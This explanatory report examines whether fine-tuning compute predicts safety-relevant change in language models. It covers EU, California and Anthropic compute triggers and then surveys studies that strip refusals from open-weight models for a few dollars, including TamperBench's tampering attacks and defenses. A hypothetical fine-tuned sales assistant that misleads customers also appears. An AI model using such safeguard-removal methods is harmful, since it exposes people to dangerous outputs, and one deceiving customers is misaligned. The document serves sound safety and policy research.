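# Does fine-tuning compute predict how much a model's safety-relevant behavior changes?

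## What do fine-tuning compute and safety-relevant change mean?

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained AI model on a smaller set of data or tasks. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images, or a software firm might fine-tune one on its own code. Like the original training, fine-tuning requires arithmetic operations, and some regulators use the number of operations, or compute, to decide when a modified model needs fresh scrutiny. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the European Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Such a test makes sense only if compute tracks how much the model's behavior has changed. Checking whether it does requires a definition of both quantities.

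### Training, retraining and open weights

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training gradually adjusts. Most of the adjustment happens in pretraining, when the model learns to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in text containing trillions of them. Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts.

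Fine-tuning comes afterwards and takes two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of the output the developer wants. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and the training process rewards the good ones and penalizes the bad. The reward can come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the result. Developers also use fine-tuning to teach a model to decline dangerous requests.

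Other people can continue fine-tuning a model after its developer stops, most easily when the model has open weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters the public can download. It stresses that nobody can take back such a release and that the developer can no longer see what users do with the model. Some users remove the safeguards on purpose, while others weaken them by accident, since fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets can also weaken a model's safety training.

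Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular method that needs fewer resources, freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, reports a 10,000-fold cut in trained parameters and a threefold cut in chip memory for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. The amount of computation falls far less, because every token still passes through the frozen weights.

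### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning additions and multiplications of decimal numbers, that a training run performs. For most language models a short formula gives a fair estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from three steps, each of which takes two operations per parameter per token. In the first, a token passes forward through the model, and each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, as *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, explains. Training then works backward from the error in the model's prediction. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models for satellite data, describes the two backward steps for a single layer with n weights. One uses 2n operations to find how the error depends on the layer's inputs, which is used to correct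 the layers beneath. The other uses 2n operations to find how the error depends on the layer's weights, which is used to update them. With the forward pass, the total is 6n.

The formula goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which left out the part of the compute that grows with the length of the text the model processes at once. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) counted the operations of three Llama 2 models more fully and got totals 12 to 20 percent above the formula's. For models that use only some of their parameters for any given token, the parameter count should include only the active ones.

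The European Commission (2025), in the annex to its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, gives the same formula and accepts estimates within an error margin of 30 percent. It also allows a hardware-based estimate, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the fraction of that speed they reached. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) discusses both methods and identifies complex architectures as a difficulty. An error of a fifth matters close to a legal threshold, but very little when comparing training runs whose compute differs by a factor of a million, as is often the case in this subject.

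Reinforcement learning takes more compute per token because the model has to generate answers before it can learn from them. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the operation counts for one widely used method. Generating the text takes 2 operations per parameter per token, and learning from it takes the usual 6. Many setups also run the text through a reference copy of the model to compare the two models' output probabilities, which takes another 2. The total is 8 or 10 operations instead of 6, and it applies to every answer the model samples, usually several per question.

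The chips also work less efficiently while generating text. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI training, assumes that they reach 5 to 20 percent of peak speed in reinforcement learning, compared with 15 to 35 percent in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The same number of operations can therefore take quite different amounts of chip time and money.

The total also depends on accounting rules. For models that EU law treats as posing systemic risk, the European Commission counts the operations used to generate private training data, including data the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count. The compute behind a separate reward model, or behind a larger model whose outputs serve as training data, need not count. Two developers could therefore produce similar models with quite different official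 totals.

### A worked example

Take a model of 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the figures that *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists for one of Meta's Llama models. Its training compute is about

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

Now someone fine-tunes it on 1,000 examples of 500 tokens each and goes through the set three times. That makes 1.5 million tokens, and the compute is about

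6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^6) = 7.2 × 10^16 FLOP.

The compute ratio, meaning the compute of the modification divided by the training compute of the original model, is one in ten million. The number of parameters cancels out, so for full supervised fine-tuning the ratio is just fine-tuning tokens over pretraining tokens. In chip time, a single Nvidia A100 running at its peak of 312 trillion operations per second would finish the fine-tuning in under four minutes. The pretraining would occupy it for about 73 years. (Real chips run well below their peak, which stretches both figures.)

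Reinforcement learning on the same scale takes more compute, but still very little compared with pretraining. Suppose the model writes eight answers to each of 1,000 questions, with each question and answer together again 500 tokens long, and does this three times. At 10 operations per parameter per token, this uses 9.6 × 10^17 FLOP, roughly 1/750,000 of the pretraining compute.

Developers' own fine-tuning runs are much larger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) reports that fine-tuning usually takes about 1 percent as much compute as pretraining. The highest figure its authors knew of was 14 percent, excluding a small robotics model at about 200 percent. Companies have since begun to use much more compute for reinforcement learning. The newsletter *Model Drop* (Handy AI, 2026) reports that Cursor, which makes programming tools, built Composer 2.5 on open weights from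 the Chinese company Moonshot, and that Cursor's training accounted for 85 percent of the model's total compute. If that total includes Moonshot's own training, the ratio of fine-tuning to pretraining compute is between 5 and 6. Fine-tuning runs therefore span more than seven orders of magnitude, a range wide enough that the measure could in principle separate light modifications from heavy ones very well.

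### What can change

A safety-relevant change is a difference between a model's results on a safety test before and after fine-tuning. These differences have no common scale because researchers measure refusals, dangerous capabilities and propensities, and score each differently.

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines to answer. Testers give the model a fixed list of such requests, and a person or a second model judges whether each reply is a refusal. If a model declines 95 of 100 requests before fine-tuning and 60 afterwards, its refusal rate has fallen by 35 percentage points. The rate depends on the requests chosen and on how strictly the judge treats evasive or half-helpful replies, so it is hard to compare across studies but can be compared within a study that uses the same list and judge before and after fine-tuning.

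A dangerous capability is something a model can do in a hazardous field, such as biology or hacking, when it tries. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account in which a system has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried", and distinguishes having a capability from showing it on a given occasion. Testers score capabilities with exam questions or practical tasks, often against human experts. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a model for programming, includes tests on human pathogens and virology. On the human pathogens test, experts scored 31.0 percent, Code World Model 31.2 percent, and OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b 48.1 percent. On the virology test, they scored 22.0, 23.8 and 40.7 percent respectively. The margins of error on the models' scores range from about 6 to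 9 points, so a change after fine-tuning would have to be fairly large to be distinguishable from noise.

A low score is also weaker evidence than a high one. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability, and a model may be capable of worse behavior than testers find.

A propensity is what a model tends to do unprompted, such as deceive or seek reward, as distinct from what it is able to do. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that knows how to instruct someone in making a bioweapon but refrains from doing so. Evaluators measure a propensity by giving the model a choice and counting what it chooses. *PropensityBench* (2025) does this with agent tasks in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and self-proliferation (a model spreading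 copies of itself), and varies whether the available tools have harmful or innocent names. Across the models it covers, safety on the benchmark had a correlation of only about 0.10 with general ability, as rated by human voters on LMArena. This makes it unlikely that a capability test could replace a propensity test, but the correlation compares finished models and doesn't show what happens when one of them is fine-tuned.

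The measures can still interfere with one another. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) compared systems with similar capabilities and found that differences in traits such as risk aversion led to predictable differences in task performance. In the paper's example, a model with good communication skills and little tendency to manipulate is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks, though not for lack of skill.

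Refusals distort capability scores even more directly. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a pre-release study of gpt-oss by OpenAI staff, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report that the release version scored 0.0 on one written biology test because it refused to answer. The score rose after further training removed the refusals. The researchers attribute the gains on their biology tests partly to the removal of refusals and partly to new ability. The gains from removing refusals count as elicitation, because the model already had the ability that the training brought out.

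Three companies could each fine-tune the 8-billion-parameter model from the example above with the same 7.2 × 10^16 FLOP but different data. The first company's model might stop refusing harmful requests, with no change in its virology knowledge or honesty. The second, trained on microbiology papers, might score higher on virology, with no change in refusals or honesty. The third, trained as a sales assistant, might start misleading customers about refunds but still refuse every request about weapons and gain no biology knowledge.

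The case in which refusals disappeared closely resembles a real one. Wallace and colleagues reduced gpt-oss's refusal rate on unsafe requests to near 0 percent while it kept its performance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The match is imperfect because GPQA measures general scientific ability, not hazardous knowledge. The sales assistant example here is hypothetical.

### What "predict" could mean

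The weakest claim is about dose: within one training setup, more compute gives more change. Keep the model, the data and the method fixed, train for longer, and see whether the refusal rate (say) keeps falling. For ordinary task performance there is good evidence of this pattern. Shen and colleagues trained small language models on chess and then applied reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Over the range they studied, the reward R that a model earned followed a line in the logarithm of the compute C:

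R = R_ref + B × (log10 C − log10 C_ref)

Here R_ref is the reward at a reference amount of compute C_ref, and B is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. The line cannot continue forever, because the gains shrink near the top of the scale. A refusal rate has a similar limit, since it cannot fall below zero. Once it reaches that limit, more compute does not increase the measured change.

A stronger claim is that compute ranks different setups correctly, meaning that whichever of two modifications uses more compute changes the model more. This claim can fail even if the dose claim holds in every setup. In the chess experiments, B differed between models and grew with the amount of pretraining. Suppose B is 0.02 for one model and 0.06 for another, and both start from the same reference compute. A hundredfold increase in compute then gains the first model 0.04, while a tenfold increase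 gains the second 0.06, so the run with ten times the compute produces the smaller change. Differences in data could have the same effect. A matched-compute comparison tests this directly by holding the amount of training fixed and varying something else. If the outcomes then differ greatly, the difference cannot be due to compute.

Regulators need a compute threshold that separates modifications that matter from those that don't. Few important changes should fall below the threshold and few trivial ones above it, which doesn't require a smooth curve or a correct ranking of every pair. Someone has to decide beforehand how large a change is important. Heim and Koessler warn that a low threshold can cover too many models and a high one too few. They defend compute thresholds as a first filter for pretraining, where scaling laws (measured regularities between compute and a model's prediction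 error) support them. In 2024 they saw no such empirical basis for fine-tuning and advised leaving its compute out of the count. The chess study has since found a similar law for reinforcement learning, with similar results from one model trained on mathematics, but the law covers how well models solve problems, not what they refuse or how they tend to behave.

Missing an important modification is a more serious sorting error than flagging a trivial one. A trivial modification above the compute threshold puts its developer through an unnecessary review, but an important one below it reaches users without any review, and nobody can recall it if the developer has published the weights.

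## Why do some rules use compute to judge a modified model?

The European Union has the most explicit compute test for modified models. Its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks, to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act classifies the most advanced of these models as posing systemic risk, and presumes that a model does so once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against cyberattacks.

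Under the Act, fine-tuning such a model can produce a new one. The Act does not specify when a downstream modifier (someone other than the original provider who changes a model already on the market) takes on a provider's duties. The European Commission, which enforces this part of the law, clarified this in July 2025.

### The one-third rule

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025, paragraphs 60 to 67), a downstream modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The idea behind this legal test comes from EU product law, where an important overhaul can turn an existing product into a new one. The "indicative criterion" for applying the test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

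The 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier worked example took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train, so a third of its training compute is 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. A company would have to fine-tune it on more than 5 trillion tokens to reach that amount, compared with the 1.5 million tokens used in the example's fine-tuning run.

If a modifier cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original model took, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold. If the original model poses systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Otherwise it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22, because the Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose above 10^23. The original model usually took more compute than the 10^23 or 10^25 FLOP used in its place, so the fixed threshold is usually lower, and therefore stricter, than the main rule's. For the 8-billion-parameter model,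 the fixed threshold would be about 690 billion tokens instead of 5 trillion.

The modifier's duties after crossing the compute threshold depend on the original model. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the modifier has to document only the modification, and the copyright policy and data summary cover only the new data. For a systemic-risk model, the modifier also has to notify the Commission and assess and mitigate risks.

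In paragraph 65, the European Commission says the threshold is "based on the expectation" that a model modified with this much compute "will display a significant change". It also expects such a modification to have used a lot of data and, for a systemic-risk model, to have altered the risk in ways the original provider could not reasonably foresee. It cites no experiment for these expectations and doesn't explain why the threshold is a third rather than, say, a tenth. Even if heavy training always changes a model significantly, light training might do so too, and the Commission gives no argument that it doesn't. A study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre has looked at measuring behavioral change itself.

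It is unclear how the rules treat a small fine-tuning run that causes a large change. The guidelines are not binding, the compute criterion is only indicative, and the European Commission writes that a case-by-case assessment will always be necessary. The guidelines expressly allow exceptions on both sides of the compute figure used to decide whether a model is general-purpose, but the paragraphs on modifiers contain no such provision. The one-third figure looks more like a fixed rule in the Commission's *General FAQ*, which says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute. A company whose small fine-tuning run drastically changed a model's capabilities could therefore be a provider under the legal test but not under the FAQ.

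The Commission says that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, which it calls primarily forward-looking. This is consistent with the figures that Heim and Koessler collected in 2024, in which every ratio was well below a third except that of one small robotics model. Cursor's Composer 2.5 may now be an exception, at about 17 times the threshold if the reported total includes Moonshot's original training.

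### What the ratio measures

A fixed limit on the number of operations would allow fewer tokens of fine-tuning on a larger model, because each token takes more operations. A limit of 10^22 FLOP would allow about 1.7 trillion tokens on a model with 1 billion parameters, but only 24 billion on one with 70 billion. Paragraph 66 gives this as the reason for a relative threshold. A ratio avoids the problem because the number of parameters cancels out, as in the earlier worked example, leaving fine-tuning tokens divided by pretraining tokens.

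The length of the original training doesn't cancel, though, so a fixed set of fine-tuning examples is a smaller fraction of the original compute the longer the original model was trained. The annex to the guidelines gives parameter and token counts for several unnamed models, three of which illustrate the effect. The last two columns are calculated from those counts.

| Model in the annex | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Fine-tuning tokens at the one-third line | Compute ratio for 4 trillion new tokens |
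|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 2.6 billion | 10 trillion | 3.3 trillion | 40% |
| D | 1.5 billion | 18 trillion | 6 trillion | 22% |
| E | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 12 trillion | 11% |

Someone who trains Model G on 4 trillion new tokens meets the criterion, but someone who trains Model D or Model E on the same text does not. Ordinary fine-tuning is far below the threshold for every model, but its share also shrinks as pretraining grows. The 1.5 million tokens in the earlier example are about one part in 7 million of Model G's pretraining and one part in 24 million of Model E's.

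Discounting the same examples on a longer-trained model would be reasonable if models became harder to change with more training. The chess experiments by Shen and colleagues suggest otherwise, at least for performance, because models with more pretraining gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute. These results don't settle the matter, since solving puzzles is very different from refusing requests or being honest, but they don't support the discount.

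Another difficulty is that counting operations measures how much text passes through the model, but not how much of it is new or what it contains. Model G's 10 trillion training tokens were the same 61 billion tokens repeated 164 times. If a modifier now trained it once on 61 billion entirely new tokens, the model would have seen twice as much distinct text as before, yet the compute ratio would be only 0.6 percent.

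Some modifications involve hardly any training. Merging two existing models, for example, mostly means averaging their weights. The European Commission writes only that modifications "typically" involve training on additional data. It includes the training behind all the merged weights in a merged model's cumulative compute. In its paragraphs on modifiers, however, the Commission does not specify whether the second model's training should also count as compute used for the modification.

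The permitted error also matters near the threshold. A provider's compute estimate may be off by up to 30 percent, and the ratio combines two estimates. If both are off by that much in opposite directions, a reported ratio of 25 percent could be as low as 13 percent or as high as 46 percent.

### Who does the training

The same training has different legal effects depending on who carries it out. For the original provider, the European Commission treats everything from the start of the large pretraining run onward as one model, including training after release. If a lab releases a model and later trains it further with an extra 50% of the original compute, it still has the same model in law. If an unrelated company does identical training on the published weights, that company becomes the provider of a new model. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the lab's online service, the Commission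 decides case by case who the modifier is, and control over the weights may be an important factor.

The difference makes more sense as a rule about responsibility. For as long as the model exists, the original provider must keep its documentation up to date and, for a systemic-risk model, continuously assess and reduce the risks. Further training by the same company doesn't end those duties, so there is no need to identify a new provider. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also commit to updating their documentation for new versions of the same model.

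A third of the original compute is thus the point at which someone else becomes responsible for the modified model, not the point at which a lab has to retest its own model. Below that threshold, the modifier has no provider duties for the modified model, and the only systemic-risk assessment is the original provider's. Paragraph 65 describes the changes in risk above the threshold as ones the original provider cannot reasonably foresee, which implies that it can foresee those below.

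That is plausible for a lab that hosts the model and can see what its customers train it on, but a lab that has published the weights usually can't see this. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the draft and final guidelines, advises original providers to consider what their licenses should require from modifiers, such as information about the modified model's performance.

### From the draft to enforcement

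The European Commission's first proposal, in its April 2025 *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope*, used fixed thresholds instead. A modifier would presumably become the provider of a general-purpose model at about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and of a systemic-risk model at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model already posed such a risk. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the lower threshold works out at a little under 70 billion tokens, and the final rule allows about 70 times as much.

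The draft thresholds also applied to the original provider. A lab that used more than 3 × 10^21 FLOP to modify its own general-purpose model would have created a distinct model with its own documentation. The final guidelines dropped this rule and the language of presumption.

They also dropped a test based on total compute. Under the draft, a modifier would have had the duties for systemic-risk models if the original model was below 10^25 FLOP, the modification took the combined total above that threshold, and the modifier knew the original figure. For example, a modification of 2 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the draft rule would have applied. The modification uses only 22 percent as much compute as the original, so the modifier does not meet the final criterion. The Commission had been concerned that nobody would have assessed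 the systemic risks of such a model, since the original provider had no duty to do so.

The Commission's AI Office wrote in its draft that it assumed no downstream modification at the time significantly changed systemic risk. It cited no evidence for this, and the final version omits the sentence.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand information, evaluate models, order a model's withdrawal from the market and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The lawyer Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August. There is no sign so far that enforcement has changed the one-third rule.

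The rules may come to consider more than compute. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes an AI Office document in which a modifier's obligations may depend on the level of modification and on control over the resulting system, but the summary gives no detail. The thresholds may also change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarizes a report of an internal note that listed a review of compute thresholds among the year's priorities. If the Commission raised the 10^25 threshold, the fallback threshold for modified systemic-risk models would also rise, because it is a third of that number.

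### Triggers in California and at Anthropic

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A developer that trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later adds 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning therefore has a frontier model, even though neither stage reaches the threshold alone.

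The California law uses compute to determine which models it covers, but not which later changes require a new disclosure. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law sets no compute threshold for "substantially modified". Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide that a modification is substantial enough. Even a small fine-tuning run on a model above the law's compute threshold could therefore in principle require a new report, if the developer judges the result substantially different.

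An earlier California bill, SB 1047, came closer to the European approach. It would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

Anthropic used a compute trigger to decide when to reassess its models. Under version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, a new model needed a comprehensive assessment if it was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed, which the company defined as a fourfold or greater increase in effective compute. Effective compute adjusts the raw number of operations for better training methods, so a training run counts double if its method needs half the operations to reach the same performance. A run that also used twice as many operations would reach the fourfold trigger.

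Anthropic's policy also required a new assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements in elicitation had accumulated. The company said it used a time period because it did not yet have a metric for estimating their effect more precisely. Anthropic therefore did not rely on compute alone to judge changes after pretraining, even though it used a compute-based measure to compare successive models. Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, dropped the fourfold trigger. Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months and adds an analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those already covered.

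### The case for compute

A company can know how much compute it will use before it starts training. Large training runs require budgets and reserved chips, and even a small fine-tuning job has a planned number of tokens. The company can therefore work out whether it will cross a legal threshold, and prepare the paperwork or choose a smaller run. It can test the modified model's behavior only after it has finished and paid for the training.

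The calculation also needs only a few figures that the company already has, and a regulator can compare the result with hardware logs and invoices. A good safety evaluation takes experts, suitable test questions and decisions about scoring, and few of the many companies that fine-tune models have staff who could run one. Two competent teams may also get different refusal rates from the same model, whereas their compute estimates should roughly agree. In the April draft, the European Commission described benchmarks as still too immature to provide reliable criteria for classifying general-purpose models.

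Another reason is legal certainty. In the same draft, the European Commission acknowledged that training compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, but called it "the best metric for legal certainty" at the time. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not?* similarly said that companies should find the 10^23 criterion for general-purpose models fairly easy to check. A firm that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand customer emails can be confident that it used far less than a third of the original compute, even without exact figures for either run. Firms near the threshold have less certainty, because some estimation error is permitted and the criterion is only indicative.

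These advantages all concern how easy compute is to measure and apply, and they would remain even if compute were unrelated to how much a model had changed. The Commission defends compute as a rough guide to generality and capabilities, a use that scaling laws for pretraining give some support. It makes no comparable case for using compute to judge changes in refusals or propensities, which can alter a model's risk without making it more capable.

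## How little compute can remove a model's refusals?

Researchers have removed most of a language model's refusals with less than a millionth of the compute that went into its original training. Three early studies of how easily fine-tuning removes refusals came out in October 2023. Later studies tested newer and larger models, and most give enough detail to estimate the ratio of fine-tuning compute to original training compute.

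### From ten examples to a trillion parameters

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained two models on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples, going through each set five times. One was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's paid service, and the other was the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2. They then sent each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate the replies from 1 to 5. After ten examples, at a cost of under $0.20, the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies with the worst rating rose from 1.8 to 88.8 percent. Llama 2's rose from 0.3 to 50.0 percent after ten examples, and to 80.0 percent after 100. (This is not quite the reverse of a refusal rate, because a vague or half-harmful reply is neither a refusal nor a 5.)

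In the same study, adding 100 examples of refusals to the 100 harmful examples doubled the size of the training set but reduced the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies that got the worst rating from 91.8 percent to 23.0 percent. The larger run changed the model much less because it used different data.

In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight open-weight models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, using 100 examples and less than an hour on one chip for each. On 200 test questions from categories absent from the training examples, the models gave forbidden answers to between 0 and 25.5 percent before fine-tuning and between 98.0 and 99.5 percent afterwards. General ability hardly changed. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 averaged 55.8 on six standard tests before fine-tuning and 55.1 after.

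Removing refusals from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 cost more. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) used a single chip and spent less than $200, including the cost of generating the training data. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95 percent), and the fine-tuned model refused 5 (0.6 percent). Lermen and colleagues withheld their dataset and did not state its size, but a later paper from the same research group, Volkov's *Badllama 3* (2024), puts it at about 5,000 examples.

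Volkov also shows that the price fell quickly. Removing Llama 3's refusals took five minutes and cost less than $0.50 for the 8-billion-parameter model, and took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50 for the 70-billion-parameter model. The smaller model went from attempting to answer 3.6 percent of requests about chemical and biological weapons or drugs to attempting 96.4 percent. Its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 76 to 68 percent.

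A more recent case involves a far larger model, Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It has 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any given token, according to its model card, *Kimi K2.5*. Researchers from Constellation, the Anthropic Fellows Program, Brown University and other institutions evaluated it in April 2026. Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* reports that they fine-tuned it with less than $500 of compute and about ten hours of work, cutting refusals from 100 to 5 percent.

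Some changes remove a model's refusals with almost no training. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) discusses this problem in connection with terrorist misuse of open-weight models.

### TamperBench

These studies used different models, requests and judges, so it is hard to tell whether some models resist better than others. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models and scored all the results the same way. Tampering here means any change to a model's weights or internal states that weakens its safeguards, on purpose or by accident. The models came from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families and had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

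Six of the nine kinds of attack train the model on harmful data, and two train it on harmless data. For these eight, a program searched for the most damaging settings, running 40 trials for every pair of model and method. The ninth alters the model's internal states while the model runs. One attempt takes seven to eight times as much computation as a fine-tuning attack, so the researchers used one fixed configuration instead of searching.

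They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, a test that scores replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1. A second model judges whether the reply is a refusal and, if it isn't, how specific and convincing it is, so a model that agrees to everything but writes nonsense scores low. They then chose the most harmful of the 40 trials, excluding any in which the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by more than 10 percent of its original value. Without this limit, the search could pick a model that had lost much of its general ability. In one case, Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score dropped from 59 to 18 percent.

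Even with the cap, the worst-case score was above 0.74 for all 21 models. For the models of 7 and 8 billion parameters without added defenses, it was between 0.86 and 0.90. The choice of method made only a modest difference: averaged over the models, the six methods that use harmful data scored between 0.76 and 0.84. (The two that use harmless data raised scores too, though by less.)

The worst-case score measures how harmful a model is after tampering, not how much the tampering changed it, and some models started high. The instruction-trained Mistral model scored 0.64 before tampering and 0.90 at worst afterwards, so most of its harmfulness was there from the start. A lower score also doesn't always mean that a model kept more of its refusals. Under the malicious methods, the smallest Qwen3 base model refused about as often as the 8-billion-parameter one (12 and 10 percent), but it averaged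 0.76 rather than 0.84 because its harmful answers were of lower quality.

### Models with added defenses

Developers can try to make refusals harder to remove by training the model differently before release. Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 8B that other research groups had hardened this way. The most resistant version was trained with TAR, which simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training. Its worst-case score was 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the ordinary model. But even before any tampering, the TAR version scored only about 18 percent on MMLU-Pro, against about 45 percent for the ordinary model. CRL, which pushes the model's internal representations of harmful requests together, preserved the model's ability but gave almost no protection, with a worst-case score of 0.87.

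Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defenses themselves to three 8-billion-parameter models. No defense withstood all the attacks while preserving the model's ability. Two defenses cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 40 percent to below 10 and still left average harmfulness at 0.70 or more. Poor settings may explain some of these results, because the researchers mostly used the defaults from the defenses' original papers.

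They therefore tuned two of the defenses against a deliberately weak attack, limited to 64 training steps and only 2 percent harmful data. This helped in some cases. One defense, Booster, reduced Qwen3-8B's score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. But after the full attack, every defended model still scored at least 0.82. The full attack allows longer training and uses a larger share of harmful data, so it is unclear from this comparison which of these differences overcomes the defense.

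Removing refusals would take little compute even if defenses were much better. According to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, developers often report that their defenses resist thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while independent testers find that the best defenses last several hundred. On Llama 3 8B, 10,000 steps of the largest size in TamperBench would use about 1/46,000 of the model's pretraining compute.

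### The compute ratios

None of these studies reports a compute ratio, so we estimated the ratios in the table from fairly rough assumptions about the numbers of fine-tuning and pretraining tokens. Yang and colleagues' examples average about 180 words, or roughly 250 tokens, and we assumed the same length for the other two studies from 2023. We also assumed 2 trillion pretraining tokens for Llama 2, 15 trillion each for Llama 3 and Kimi K2.5, and three passes through the data for Lermen and colleagues.

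The Volkov estimate assumes that an Nvidia A100 chip ran at peak speed for all of the reported minutes. The Kimi K2.5 estimate assumes that the whole $500 went to renting A100s at $2 an hour. The TamperBench figures are for the longest run its search allowed on one chip, which was 1,024 steps of 16 examples, with every example at the maximum of 2,048 tokens. They also assume that the test of the 70-billion-parameter model had the same limits.

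| Study | Model | Examples | Cost | Before and after | Estimated compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 | Under $0.20 | Worst-rated replies: 1.8% to 88.8% | Unknown |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 10 | Not given | Worst-rated replies: 0.3% to 50.0% | 1 in 160 million |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 100 | Not given | Worst-rated replies: 0.3% to 80.0% | 1 in 16 million |
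| Yang and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 100 | Under 1 chip-hour | Refusals: 100% to 1.5% | 1 in 3.2 million |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 2 13B | 100 | Under 1 chip-hour | Refusals: 100% to 0.5% | 1 in 5.3 million |
| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2 70B | About 5,000 | Under $200 | Refusals: 95% to 0.6% | 1 in 530,000 |
| Volkov | Llama 3 8B | 5,000 to 18,000 | Under $0.50 | Chemical and biological requests attempted: 3.6% to 96.4% | At most 1 in 7.7 million |
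| Volkov | Llama 3 70B | 5,000 to 18,000 | Under $2.50 | Chemical and biological requests attempted: 7.1% to 96.4% | At most 1 in 7.5 million |
| Hossain and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 1,350 | Not given | StrongREJECT: 0.88 at worst afterwards | At most 1 in 450,000 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Llama 3 70B | 64 | Not given | StrongREJECT: 0.93 afterwards | At most 1 in 450,000 |
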